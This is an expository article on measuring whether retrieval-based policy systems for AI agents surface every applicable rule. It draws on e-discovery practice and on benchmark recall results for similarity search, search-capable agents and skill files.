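# Measuring whether retrieval-based policy systems surface every rule that should apply

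## Background: rule retrieval, document review and the measures they share

A retrieval-based policy system is an AI system with more rules than its builders want to put in the model's prompt at once. The builders keep the full collection, called the policy store, outside the model. For each decision, a component called the retriever selects a few rules and adds them to the prompt, and the model works from those alone.

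Suppose an electronics shop runs a customer-service agent with 1,000 rules. A customer wants to return a two-week-old laptop that runs hot and has started to bulge at the back. The retriever returns 20 rules about return windows, refunds, proof of purchase and shipping labels. The agent breaks none of them and emails the customer a prepaid postal label. But one of the other 980 rules is an exception that forbids sending a device with a possibly damaged battery by post. The retriever didn't return that rule, and the customer hadn't mentioned a battery.

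The reply looks fine when checked against the 20 rules in the prompt. The system's log may list the 980 rules that were left out, but it doesn't show which of them applied. To find out how often the retriever leaves out a rule that applies, someone has to review rules it rejected and judge whether they applied.

### Why builders select rules

Builders could drop the retriever and load all 1,000 rules every time, but they avoid this because models tend to follow long lists of instructions less reliably than short ones. Parlant's *Motivation*, an introduction to an open-source framework for customer-facing agents, gives this reason for the framework's design, in which an operator can write hundreds of rules but the model receives only the few that match the current situation. This is a vendor's argument for its own product, but experimental results are consistent with it. In *Prompt Design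 at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 80 rules at once and got no fully compliant response from any of them, though this test was harder than using a policy store because every rule applied. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) found that a model repaired somewhat more of the biased Wikipedia sentences when given about 21 selected rules than when given the full set.

Rules in these stores usually pair a condition with an action. In one of Parlant's examples, the condition is roughly that the agent has suggested a fix that did not work, and the action is to ask whether the user would rather talk to a person. A rule is applicable when the situation satisfies its condition, where the situation includes the request, the conversation so far and any facts the system has read. Sun and colleagues define applicability in the same way and show why wording is a poor guide to it. In their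 example, a Wikipedia sentence calls Hamas a "militant organization", and a search for similar text finds advice on describing political movements. The rule that governs the sentence is about stating disputed characterizations in Wikipedia's own voice, and it shares few words with the sentence. Parlant's *Guideline Matching* has a plainer case, a rule for customers whose card "was already declined". Matching on similar wording can identify conversations about declined cards, but it cannot reliably distinguish those where the decline has already happened.

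The retriever may also have less information than the model it serves. IBM's *Guidelines*, a documentation page for a platform on which companies build agents, describes a selection step that reads only the last 20 messages and the rules' conditions. This step has no access to the agent's tools or to stored facts such as the customer's account tier. A later step has access to all of this, but it works with the rules already chosen, and IBM warns that nothing reconciles the two steps if the selection was wrong.

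### The same problem in lawsuits

Lawyers have argued for years about how to show that a search was complete. In American civil litigation, each side can require the other to hand over documents relevant to the dispute. This is called discovery, or e-discovery when the material is electronic. The party that holds the documents also searches them. As Oard and Webber (2013) point out in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, the requesting party therefore has to describe what it wants without access to the collection.

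Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*), the duty to produce documents covers only non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. A lawyer who signs a response to a request certifies, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the response is consistent with the rules, but does not certify that the search found everything. Still, Oard and Webber explain that a court can penalize a party for handing over too little or for burying the relevant documents under irrelevant ones.

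At first, junior lawyers read every document. In three years of review exercises that Oard and Webber cite, reviewers averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour, so a million documents would take 40,000 to 50,000 hours. Keyword searches reduced the number of documents to read. Later came technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from human labels which documents to put forward. In *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2020) describe their 2011 experiment, in which two TAR methods did at least as well as exhaustive manual review with a tiny fraction of the effort. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have since approved the use of TAR. Grossman and Cormack hold the trademark on one form of TAR, so they have a stake in its success, but they also say that most of the TAR methods in the US government's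 trials did worse than manual review.

Every search method leaves some documents unselected, which lawyers call the null set or the discard pile. Reading all of them would show how complete the search was, but would require the work the search was meant to save. Lawyers therefore read a random sample of the pile to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed. In *Victor Stanley v. Creative Pipe*, which Oard and Webber quote, Magistrate Judge Grimm called sampling "the only prudent way" to test a keyword search.

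### What the lawyers believed they had found

The classic evidence against relying on searchers to judge their own results comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which followed the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. The defense had just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, in IBM's full-text search system STAIRS. The lawyers stipulated that they needed at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to any request. Two of them wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals ran the searches. Each search went through as many revisions as the lawyer wanted and ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

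To find what the searches had missed, Blair and Maron then drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these documents without knowing that they were samples. For the 40 requests scored, the searches had found on average 20 percent of the relevant documents. Each request's figure is a maximum, because it leaves out any relevant documents that the searches missed outside the sampled parts.

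The trouble was that the documents described the same event in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event used that word, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting referred to it indirectly, opening with a remark that everyone knew why they were there.

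On average, 79 percent of the documents that came back were relevant. Grossman and Cormack conclude that the lawyers did not notice what was missing because they mistook mostly relevant results for complete ones. Blair and Maron tested this explanation and could not confirm it. The share of relevant documents was somewhat higher, at 85.4 percent, where the lawyer had accepted the first batch of results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

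Later evidence mostly agrees with the main result. Grossman and Cormack wrote that nobody had contradicted it in 35 years. They cite government-run trials in which keyword searches found 22 and 24 percent of the relevant documents, although an earlier round of the same trials gave 57 percent. They also cite an experiment by Dostert and Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51 to 60 percent of the relevant documents, but the average was 7 percent. A retriever built on a language model is very different from a 1985 keyword system and may well find far more. But people who see only what a search returned are still poor judges of what it missed.

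### Four measures from one table

In the laptop example, suppose someone reads all 1,000 rules against the customer's message and finds that five apply. The retriever returned two of these, along with 18 rules that did not apply. Pairing each rule with this situation gives 1,000 situation-rule pairs, which fall into four groups.

| | Applies | Does not apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 2 | 18 | 20 |
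| Not returned | 3 | 977 | 980 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of applicable rules that the retriever returned: 2 of 5, or 40 percent.
- Precision is the share of returned rules that apply: 2 of 20, or 10 percent.
- Prevalence is the share of all pairs that are applicable: 5 of 1,000, or 0.5 percent.
- Elusion is the share of the unreturned set that the retriever should have returned: 3 of 980, or 0.3 percent.

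For a document search the definitions are the same, with documents in place of pairs and "relevant" in place of "applies".

Elusion is popular in e-discovery because, as Oard and Webber note, it is easy to estimate by counting the relevant documents in a sample of the discard pile. It is also easy to misread when few items are relevant. The shop could truthfully report that 99.7 percent of the rules left out of the prompt did not apply, even though the retriever had missed three of the five that did. Missing all five would have raised elusion only to about 0.5 percent, compared with zero for a perfect retriever. Oard and Webber give the same warning about large collections with few relevant documents, where a search can return nothing relevant and still have low elusion.

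So an elusion figure means little until one sets it beside prevalence. The number of missed rules is elusion times the size of the unreturned set, and the number of applicable rules is prevalence times the number of all pairs. This gives

recall = 1 − (elusion × unreturned pairs) / (prevalence × all pairs).

When the retriever returns only a small part of the store, the two counts of pairs nearly cancel, and recall is close to 1 − elusion/prevalence. For the laptop, this approximation gives 39 percent, while the true recall is 40 percent. If prevalence were 10 percent, the same elusion would give a recall of at least 97 percent.

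Blair and Maron reported that for most requests, fewer than 2 percent of the documents in their collection were relevant. At the full 2 percent, 800 documents would be relevant. A search with their average recall and precision would return about 200 documents, 160 of them relevant, and leave the other 640 relevant ones among roughly 39,800 discarded documents. Elusion would be 1.6 percent. Someone who read 60 of the discarded documents would expect to find about one relevant document, and could easily conclude that the search had worked well when it had missed four fifths of the relevant documents. ACEDS, a professional association of e-discovery specialists, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall.

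### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Rule retrieval and document review both need to find every relevant item, whereas a web search usually succeeds if one good page is near the top. In *Which Rules Matter Now?*, a conceptual paper without experimental results, Nguy (2026) uses an example to explain why one good result is not enough for rules. An employee proposes to send two weeks of customer-support transcripts to an outside AI vendor. A selector might correctly retrieve the rules on procurement, privacy, security and AI governance but miss a rule on how long to keep temporary copies, because the proposal never mentions copies.

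In both fields, selection often runs in stages, and overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if keyword search, TAR and human reviewers each catch 70 percent of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process catches 34 percent. Parlant also selects rules in stages. It first prunes the store, typically to between 10 and 30 percent of the rules, then uses a language model to check the conditions of the remaining rules. According to its documentation, pruning may miss an unexpected turn in the conversation. If pruning kept 90 percent of the applicable rules and the model recognized 90 percent of those, overall recall would be 81 percent.

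Recall measures different things in document review and rule retrieval. A lawsuit has a few requests, perhaps millions of documents, and one production, so recall describes a single finished search. A policy system has a fixed and fairly small set of rules but an unlimited number of situations. People can read every rule and could label which ones apply to any one situation, but they cannot label every situation because most have not happened yet. Recall is therefore an average over situations, and an estimate from last month's conversations holds for next month's only to the extent that the two are alike. Repeated use also means that one defect can cause many failures. A retriever that cannot connect a bulging case with a damaged battery will fail every customer who describes the problem that way.

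Missing a document in discovery is also less serious than missing a rule. The law requires reasonable effort, and documents often repeat one another, so a missing email may do no harm if three others contain the same facts. Oard and Webber caution that high recall could be insufficient if the crucial documents are missing. This danger is much greater with rules, because one rule can override another. In an example from Parlant, one rule is to quote standard prices when a customer asks about pricing, and another is to quote enterprise prices to enterprise customers. The enterprise rule takes priority when both match. A retriever that returns only the standard-price rule has found half of the applicable rules, and the customer gets the wrong price.

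Average recall can hide how many decisions are exposed to such errors. Suppose a retriever has 80 percent recall across 100 situations, each with five applicable rules. It may have missed one rule in every situation, or all five rules in 20 situations and none in the other 80. The complete-set rate, the share of situations in which the retriever returned every applicable rule, is zero in the first case and 80 percent in the second.

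## Deciding which rules should have applied

In the laptop example, the retriever returned two of the five applicable rules, so recall was 40 percent. A looser definition of "applicable" might have included three more rules, which the retriever also missed. Recall would then have been 25 percent, with no change in the retriever. An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as applicable before measuring recall.

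### The applicable set

Sun and colleagues put the definition in one line. For a situation x and a policy store P, the applicable set is

A(x) = {r in P : cond(r) holds for x},

where cond(r) is the condition of rule r. Nobody can observe this set directly. A person or a model has to judge each situation-rule pair, and the result depends on the question they answer.

A rule should have applied if its condition held, not merely if it was relevant, meaning that it concerned the same subject as the situation. If a customer asks an airline to cancel a flight, a rule about compensation for delayed flights is relevant, but it applies only if the customer complains about a delay. Sun and colleagues tried both tests on their Wikipedia sentences. A model that judged relevance picked 34 rules per sentence on average, while one that judged whether the condition held picked 22. They also hid each rule's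 action from the second model, because they thought an appealing action would lead it to accept a rule whose condition failed. Human labellers could also judge conditions without seeing the actions.

Another candidate is the smallest set of rules that is enough to finish the task. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated bank customer service with 698 documents, gives each task a minimal list of required documents, which two reviewers audited. Minimal lists suit a benchmark that scores finished tasks, but they can leave out rules that apply. Suppose an airline lets customers cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours or if they hold a business-class ticket. Both rules apply to someone who bought a business-class ticket this morning, but either is enough to justify the cancellation, so a minimal list contains only one of them. A retriever that returned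 only the other would score zero, even though the agent could correctly cancel the ticket.

A minimal list may also leave out a prohibition that the expected solution happens not to break. For example, if the right outcome involves no compensation, an agent can reach it without seeing the rule against offering compensation unasked. That rule still applied, and an agent that had not seen it might have offered compensation.

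### One policy passage, several denominators

The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents serve simulated customers, has a short section on cancelling flights. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a human. Otherwise the agent may cancel on any of four grounds:

- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
- the airline cancelled the flight
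- it is a business flight
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

*ReIn* (2026), a paper on how conversational agents recover from errors, includes a conversation with a customer who wants to cancel a basic economy ticket because of illness. The customer has travel insurance and has not flown yet, and the booking is 43 hours old according to the current time given in the policy. Of the policy's grounds for cancellation, only insurance fits. The number of rules that apply depends on how the evaluator divides the text. The counts below exclude the section's instructions on identifying customers and paying refunds.

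| Division of the text | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| The whole section is one rule | 1 of 1 |
| Two clauses: the transfer, and the list of four grounds | 1 of 2 |
| Five rules: the transfer, and one per ground with "nothing flown yet" in its condition | 1 of 5 |
| Five checks to run whenever a customer asks to cancel | 5 of 5 |

A retriever that returned only the insurance ground would have 100 percent recall under the third division and 20 percent under the fourth.

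The third division follows the instructions Sun and colleagues gave their rule-extraction model, which were to split alternatives joined by "or", keep together conditions that must all hold, and leave an exception attached to the rule it qualifies. The fourth resembles a version of the policy in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) that has four eligibility checks followed by a "final veto" for trips already under way. That version also shows how rewriting can change a rule. Its insurance check depends on the cabin and on whether the customer bought insurance, but no longer on whether the insurance covers the customer's reason, so an insured customer who had merely changed plans would pass. Labellers who work from rewritten rules therefore need the original text as well.

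Even a document's layout can change the number of rules counted. The earlier policy in *τ-bench* (2024) has all four grounds in one bullet point, while the later one has a separate bullet point for each. Sun and colleagues also got different counts from Wikipedia's neutrality policy when they changed their extraction procedure: 119 rules with the full procedure, 84 without the step that splits compound rules, and 178 without the step that first picks out the instructions. Recall figures for two systems are therefore hard to compare unless both are based on the same units. Small rules are usually the better unit for labels, because a whole page almost always contains something that applies. If the retriever returns pages, an evaluator can still credit it for each applicable rule on them.

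Suppose the same customer had only changed plans. None of the four grounds would hold, so under the third division no rule in the passage would apply. Yet the agent needs the list of grounds to know that it should refuse. This happens because each ground is written as a permission whose condition is the customer's eligibility. The evaluator can instead write a rule whose condition is the request and whose action is to check eligibility: when a customer asks to cancel, check the four grounds and refuse if none holds. This rule applies to everyone who asks to cancel, and the retriever can find it without first working out whether the customer is eligible.

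**Definitions and cross-references.** The insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons, but these reasons are listed in the booking section, not the cancellation section. An agent with only the cancellation section would have to guess whether illness counts. A definition has no condition of its own, so a strict reader would never count it as applicable. Sun and colleagues told their model to extract a definition if it was needed to determine when a rule applies. A natural extension is to add whatever the applicable rules depend on in the given situation, but not everything they reference, because following every reference could bring in most of the store.

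*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from real rule collections such as tax and procurement rules, records the dependencies between rules as a graph. Each rule is a node, and the links represent relations such as exceptions, overrides, eligibility conditions and time limits. An average case involves about nine rules and nearly as many links. In the tax cases, models often missed supporting rules, such as those for loading data and setting the tax year. An evaluator who counted only the rules that state a tax rate or a deduction would overlook these omissions.

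**Exceptions and precedence.** A sick customer may have insurance that covers cancellation but have already flown the outbound leg, in which case the policy's transfer rule takes precedence. If every ground for cancellation requires that nothing has been flown, only the transfer rule applies. If the grounds and the transfer are separate rules with an order of priority, both the insurance rule and the transfer rule apply, and the transfer rule overrides the other. A retriever that returned only the insurance rule would have zero recall in the first case and 50 percent in the second, and the agent would wrongly cancel the trip in both. Either convention can work if the evaluator applies it consistently and records which rule overrides which. Missing only the overridden rule probably does no harm.

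**Rules that always apply.** Some rules apply at every moment, such as the airline's rule that the agent may make only one tool call at a time. Builders can keep these in the prompt permanently, but counting them then inflates recall. If the prompt contains ten such rules and the retriever misses the only two situational rules that apply, recall is still 83 percent. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) studied systems that select software tools instead of rules. Six of the tools go to every agent, so Zhang removed them from both the returned and the required sets.

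Sometimes the text does not settle whether a rule applies. The airline's agent must get an explicit "yes" before any action that updates the booking database. A parenthesis lists examples such as booking and changing the cabin, but not cancelling, although a cancellation surely updates the database. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the airline policy clause by clause and catalogues 15 gaps. A "business flight" might be one that the customer booked in business class or one that the customer later upgraded. The four grounds might limit cancellation itself or only the refund. Customers with basic economy tickets may change their cabin but not their flights, and it is unclear whether they can upgrade first and then change the flights.

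The benchmark's maintainers later dealt with some of these gaps by editing individual tasks. Cao points out that they ended up allowing the upgrade route in one task and refusing it in another, under the same clause. Cao recommends auditing a policy before collecting reference answers. For recall, it likewise makes sense to resolve ambiguities in the policy or in written labelling instructions before labelling begins. Labellers will still disagree about some pairs, but they will be working from the same interpretation of those ambiguous rules.

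### Which facts, and at what moment

In the *ReIn* conversation, the agent first explains that basic economy flights cannot be changed and brings up the insurance. The customer then mentions feeling unwell and asks to use the insurance to cancel. The insurance ground for cancelling applied only once the customer mentioned the illness, so the set of applicable rules depends on the time as well as the situation, written A(x at time t).

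If labellers use the whole transcript to decide which rules apply to the opening message, they will penalise the retriever for missing the insurance rule before the customer has mentioned the illness. Labelling only the opening message leaves that rule out of the count entirely. In realistic tests, customers often reveal relevant facts late. Simulated customers in *τ²-Bench* have instructions to reveal information gradually and to wait until the agent asks. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent freezes a customer's three lost cards before the customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

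The most useful time to label which rules apply is just before the agent does something with consequences, such as cancelling a booking or promising a refund, because a rule retrieved later can't affect that action. Rules about gathering information need an earlier check. The airline policy requires the agent to ask for the reason for a cancellation, and that rule applies as soon as the customer asks to cancel. If the retriever misses it, the agent may never ask, the customer may never mention an illness, and a labeller will find nothing in the transcript that makes the insurance rule applicable. The insurance rule is then left out of the count of applicable rules, so measured recall is too high. To catch this, labellers need a third answer, "depends on a fact not yet known", and a note of which fact.

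Some facts never come up in conversation because they are in a database the agent has not read. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file, called "Team Reference Sheet", is restricted to HR and management, but nothing the agent can see indicates this. Each of five models broke the policy in at least 54 of 60 cases with hidden facts like this.

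Whether a rule applies can depend on facts the assistant hasn't read. For example, a company's records may show that a file is restricted, so the rule against sharing restricted files applies even if the assistant never saw the restriction. Evaluators can label both the rules that apply given what the assistant read and the rules that apply given the company's records. Recall on the first set measures how well the retriever used the information it had. Rules that appear only in the second set show where the system failed to look something up. Without the second set, a system that never checked any records could have perfect recall.

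Earlier steps in a session can also make a rule apply. In another of Wu and Gong's cases, the user has the assistant read a document meant for partners, then a confidential internal report, and then asks it to email a combined summary to an outside partner. Reading either document was fine, but the rule against sending internal material outside the company applies to the email because the assistant has read the internal report. A labeller who saw only the final message could easily miss that.

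### Five ways to calculate recall

Even with the labels in place, recall can be defined in several ways. Aᵢ is the set of rules that apply in situation i, and Sᵢ is the set the retriever returned for it.

- **Pooled recall** puts all applicable pairs together: Σ|Aᵢ ∩ Sᵢ| / Σ|Aᵢ|.
- **Average recall per situation** is the mean of |Aᵢ ∩ Sᵢ| / |Aᵢ|, so every situation counts equally.
- **Recall per rule** is the share of the situations where a given rule applied in which the retriever returned it.
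- **Complete-set rate** is the share of situations in which Sᵢ contains all of Aᵢ.
- **Severity-weighted recall** is pooled recall with a weight on each pair for the harm that a miss would do.

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of airline, basketball and tax rules, calculates recall per problem and per rule, but for the rules a model applied rather than those a retriever returned. *QueryFlow* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on document retrieval, reports average recall and the complete-set rate, which it calls full recall. It leaves out questions with no supporting documents, for which recall would be zero divided by zero. An evaluator of a policy system could likewise leave out situations where no rule applies, and report how many there were.

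Pooled and average recall can differ widely. If the retriever misses the only rule that applies to one situation and finds all 19 that apply to another, pooled recall is 95 percent and average recall is 50 percent.

The share of situations in which a retriever finds every applicable rule can be much lower than the share of individual rules it finds. Suppose it finds each applicable rule with probability 0.95, independently of the others. With three applicable rules, it finds all of them in 0.95³, or 86 percent, of situations. With 18.6, matching the average number of required documents per task in *τ-Knowledge*, it finds all of them in only 39 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, it would have to find each rule with probability 0.997.

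Independence is a strong assumption. As in the earlier example with 80 percent recall, the complete-set rate also depends on whether misses cluster in the same situations. With 95 percent recall and 19 applicable rules in every situation, the rate could be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent.

Results for tool retrieval suggest that misses cluster in certain requests. In one of Zhang's tests, where requests needed a median of six tools, the retriever that most often returned the complete set found 70 percent of the required tools on average. It returned complete sets for 33 percent of requests, but would have done so for only about 12 percent if every request had needed six tools and the misses had been independent. Some requests needed as few as two tools, which explains part of the difference. A second retriever found 76 percent of the required tools on average but returned complete sets no more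 often.

Zhang also ran an agent on 60 tasks with the first retriever's selections. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where the selection included every required tool and on 2 of the other 39. When Zhang gave it exactly the required tools for those 39 tasks, it succeeded on 26, so missing tools explain most of the failures but not all.

The complete-set rate can be too strict for rules. *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), which scores the retrieval of supporting evidence in this all-or-nothing way, acknowledges that a result missing one item gets the same score as a result missing everything, and that the score ignores how severe the harm would be. For example, a set missing only a greeting rule gets the same score as a set missing only a battery rule.

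A retriever can miss a rare rule every time and still score well on most of these measures. Suppose the electronics shop labels 2,000 situations, each with five applicable rules, which makes 10,000 applicable pairs. The rule against posting damaged batteries applies in 20 of the situations. The retriever never returns it but finds every other applicable rule.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Pooled recall | 99.8% |
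| Average recall per situation | 99.8% |
| Complete-set rate | 99.0% |
| Recall for the battery rule | 0% |
| Severity-weighted recall, with the battery rule weighted 100 and all others 1 | 83.3% |

Only recall per rule shows that the retriever fails every time the battery rule matters. Averaging this measure over all rules would hide the failure again. If 500 rules applied at least once, the average would be 99.8 percent. The shop has to look at the lowest values, and it has no value for a rule that never applied in the sample.

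Severity weighting also reveals the problem, but the size of the effect depends on the weight someone chose. With a weight of 10 instead of 100, the result would be 98 percent. The shop should therefore set the weights before it finds out which rules the retriever misses.

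## How systems select rules, and the recall measured so far

A system can miss the battery rule in several ways. The rule may rank 21st when the prompt has room for 20. An agent may never search for anything about batteries. A model may check the rule and wrongly mark its condition as unmet. The possible failures depend on how the system selects rules. The four main designs are similarity search, agents that look up rules themselves, a model that checks every rule, and an index of each rule's declared scope. Some systems combine them.

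### Similarity search with a cutoff

Similarity search begins by splitting the policy documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The model also turns each new situation into a vector. The retriever scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the situation's, then returns the k highest-scoring passages.

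This design can lose a rule before any search if the split separates the rule from its exception, or during the search because the score reflects wording and topic rather than the rule's condition, as with the disputed description of Hamas. Even a perfect ranking loses rules when more than k of them apply. The condition checker that Sun and colleagues built selected about 22 rules per Wikipedia sentence. If all 22 applied and each passage contained one rule, a cutoff of 10 would limit recall to 45 percent.

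Raising k never lowers recall, since the larger set contains the smaller one, but it does not always improve the final output. When Sun and colleagues raised k from 5 passages to 20, the share of biased sentences that DeepSeek-V4 fixed rose from 55.1 to 60.8 percent, while the share that Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fixed fell from 57.0 to 53.3 percent. The extra passages may have interfered with the smaller model's corrections. Because recall and task success can move in opposite directions, a task score is a poor substitute for a recall figure.

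### How much an embedding can represent

A vector has a fixed length, which limits how many different sets of documents a retriever can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, derived a bound on this. Suppose a store has n documents and, for every possible set of k documents, some query puts exactly that set on top. Suppose also that the lowest score inside the set always exceeds the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

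d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All of these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, the larger ball has ((1 + γ)/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so queries can return at most that many different sets.

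For a policy store, the bound is easy to meet. With 1,000 rules, 20 returned at a time and γ = 0.1, it requires only 40 dimensions, and common embedding models have 768 or more. The bound becomes a problem for much larger collections, such as 10 million documents with 1,000 returned at a time. That requires 4,257 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

Trained embedding models fail long before they reach this bound. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT test from 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with two correct answers. The models struggled to find even 20 percent of the correct descriptions when they could return 100 per question. In a smaller version with 46 descriptions, the best embedding model found fewer than 60 percent when it could return two. Yet 12-dimensional vectors could represent every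 answer in the small version when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly instead of producing them with a language model.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* They proved that the number of dimensions needed to best separate relevant from irrelevant documents grows in proportion to k log(n/k), so it rises only slowly with the size of the collection. They also point out that in practice a retriever needs to return only some of the possible sets. That is surely true of rules, since most combinations of 20 rules never apply together. Neither paper gives a reason to think that a store of 1,000 rules is too large for current embeddings to represent. The difficulty is in training a model to put the vectors in the right places. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) is about this gap between what the geometry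 permits and the recall that trained models reach.

Weller and colleagues also tried other methods on LIMIT. Keyword search came close to a perfect score on the full version, but its score on the small version fell by more than 89 percent when they replaced words with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Blair and Maron's paralegals had the same problem with "accident" and "unfortunate situation". Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that could read all 46 descriptions at once, answered all 1,000 questions correctly. This shows that a model that reads everything can succeed where embeddings fail, at least on a small collection.

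### Agents that write their own searches

In the second design, the agent decides what to look up and when. It can search several times, reword its queries and follow up on what it finds. But it can only search for rules it suspects exist. An agent that sees the laptop case as an ordinary return has no reason to search for battery rules.

The most detailed recall figures for this design come from τ-Knowledge, a simulated bank built by Shi and colleagues. Its 698 documents contain about 195,000 tokens (word fragments) and cover products, internal procedures and tools. A task needs 18.6 of them on average. Each search returns ten documents, so one search could find at most 54 percent of those an average task needs.

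Shi and colleagues measured document recall as the share of a task's required documents that appeared in the agent's context at least once. The table shows the results from March 2026 for agents that all used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as their embedding model.

| Agent | Searches per task | Document recall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 8.4 | 57% | 18.3% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 9.2 | 55% | 17.5% |
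| Gemini-3-Flash | 14.0 | 53% | 18.6% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.2 | 50% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 18.1 | 43% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 4.3 | 28% | 8.3% |

Recall varied by a factor of two across the rows, even though every row used the same retriever. An evaluator therefore has to test the agent and the search tool together, and retest them after replacing either. Better search tools made less difference, and neither adding a second model to filter the results nor returning 20 documents per search instead of 10 significantly changed the completion rate. When the agents could explore the documents as files with ordinary shell commands, Claude-4.5-Opus reached 62 percent recall, the highest of any set-up. That figure is not quite comparable with the others because agents could open parts of files, so Shi and colleagues had to estimate recall from overlapping text.

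The recall figures also leave out some rules that applied, because the lists of required documents are minimal. Some conversations may have gone wrong before the agent needed the remaining documents, which would lower recall without any failed search. But the measure ignores timing, so it counts rules that the agent found too late. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. An agent that files the dispute before looking up credit limits finds this rule too late.

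Shi and colleagues attribute about 23 percent of the failures they analysed to inefficient searching and unjustified assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents recommended credit cards straight away, although the store also described referral programs for other accounts. Much like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, those agents had a plausible answer and no sign that anything was missing.

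To separate failures of search from failures of reasoning, Shi and colleagues also ran the agents without any search:

| What the agent received | Best completion rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly the required documents | 39.7% |
| Search or shell access to the store | 25.5% |
| The whole store in the prompt | about 12% |
| No documents | 2.3% |

Giving agents the right documents helped a great deal, but even then the best agent failed most tasks. Putting the whole document store in the prompt guaranteed perfect recall, but with a store this size, the models of the time did worse than when they searched.

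Agents have improved quickly since then. In a later update, Shi and colleagues reported that GPT-5.5 completed 37.4 percent of tasks and needed about half as many searches as GPT-5.2. The strongest agents kept searching as the conversation changed, for instance when a customer became frustrated or mentioned a medical emergency, while the weakest searched once at the start. At the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for tasks from the same framework, with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 percent and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5 percent. All three scored higher than the best agent did in March when it was given the required documents. Their recall is probably higher than the figures in the table above, but task-completion scores do not show by how much.

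### Instruction files that an agent opens by description

Many coding agents use a variant of this design called skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and the agent at first sees only the skill's name and a short description. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) gives the limits as 64 characters for the name and 1,024 for the description. If the description seems to fit the task, the agent reads the full instructions.

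An agent can thus miss a rule because the file's description does not mention it. If the shop kept its battery rule in a file described as "shipping hazardous goods", an agent handling a laptop return might never open that file. It would then miss every other rule in the file, so misses under this design tend to come in groups. The descriptions also take up space, roughly 100 tokens per skill according to *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026). If the shop made each of its 1,000 rules a separate skill, the descriptions alone would take up about 100,000 tokens, which brings back the long prompt that the retriever was supposed to avoid. According to *@skills* (2026), an agent can reliably trigger far fewer than a hundred skills unprompted.

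Little direct evidence exists on how often agents open the right file. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to measure this in 20,400 trials, with two models in each of four coding tools, but has no results yet. The researchers will repeat identical trials, and will also vary such things as the detail in the skill's description, the wording of the task and the number of other skills, from none to 139. Before the main trials, one reference agent has to open the right skill in 60 out of 60 attempts on each of four tasks, and the researchers will revise any task or skill that fails. Because of this screening, the study should show what makes agents less reliable at opening the right skill, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it will not show how reliable they are in ordinary projects.

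*SkillReducer*, an earlier study of whether skill descriptions could be shortened, excluded 64 of 600 skills because their original descriptions did not get the agent to open them. It also found that about a quarter of the skills it sampled from public code repositories had no description. In *SkillRouter*, an earlier benchmark with 80,000 skills, search methods were 37 to 44 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right skill when they searched only names and descriptions than when they searched the full text.

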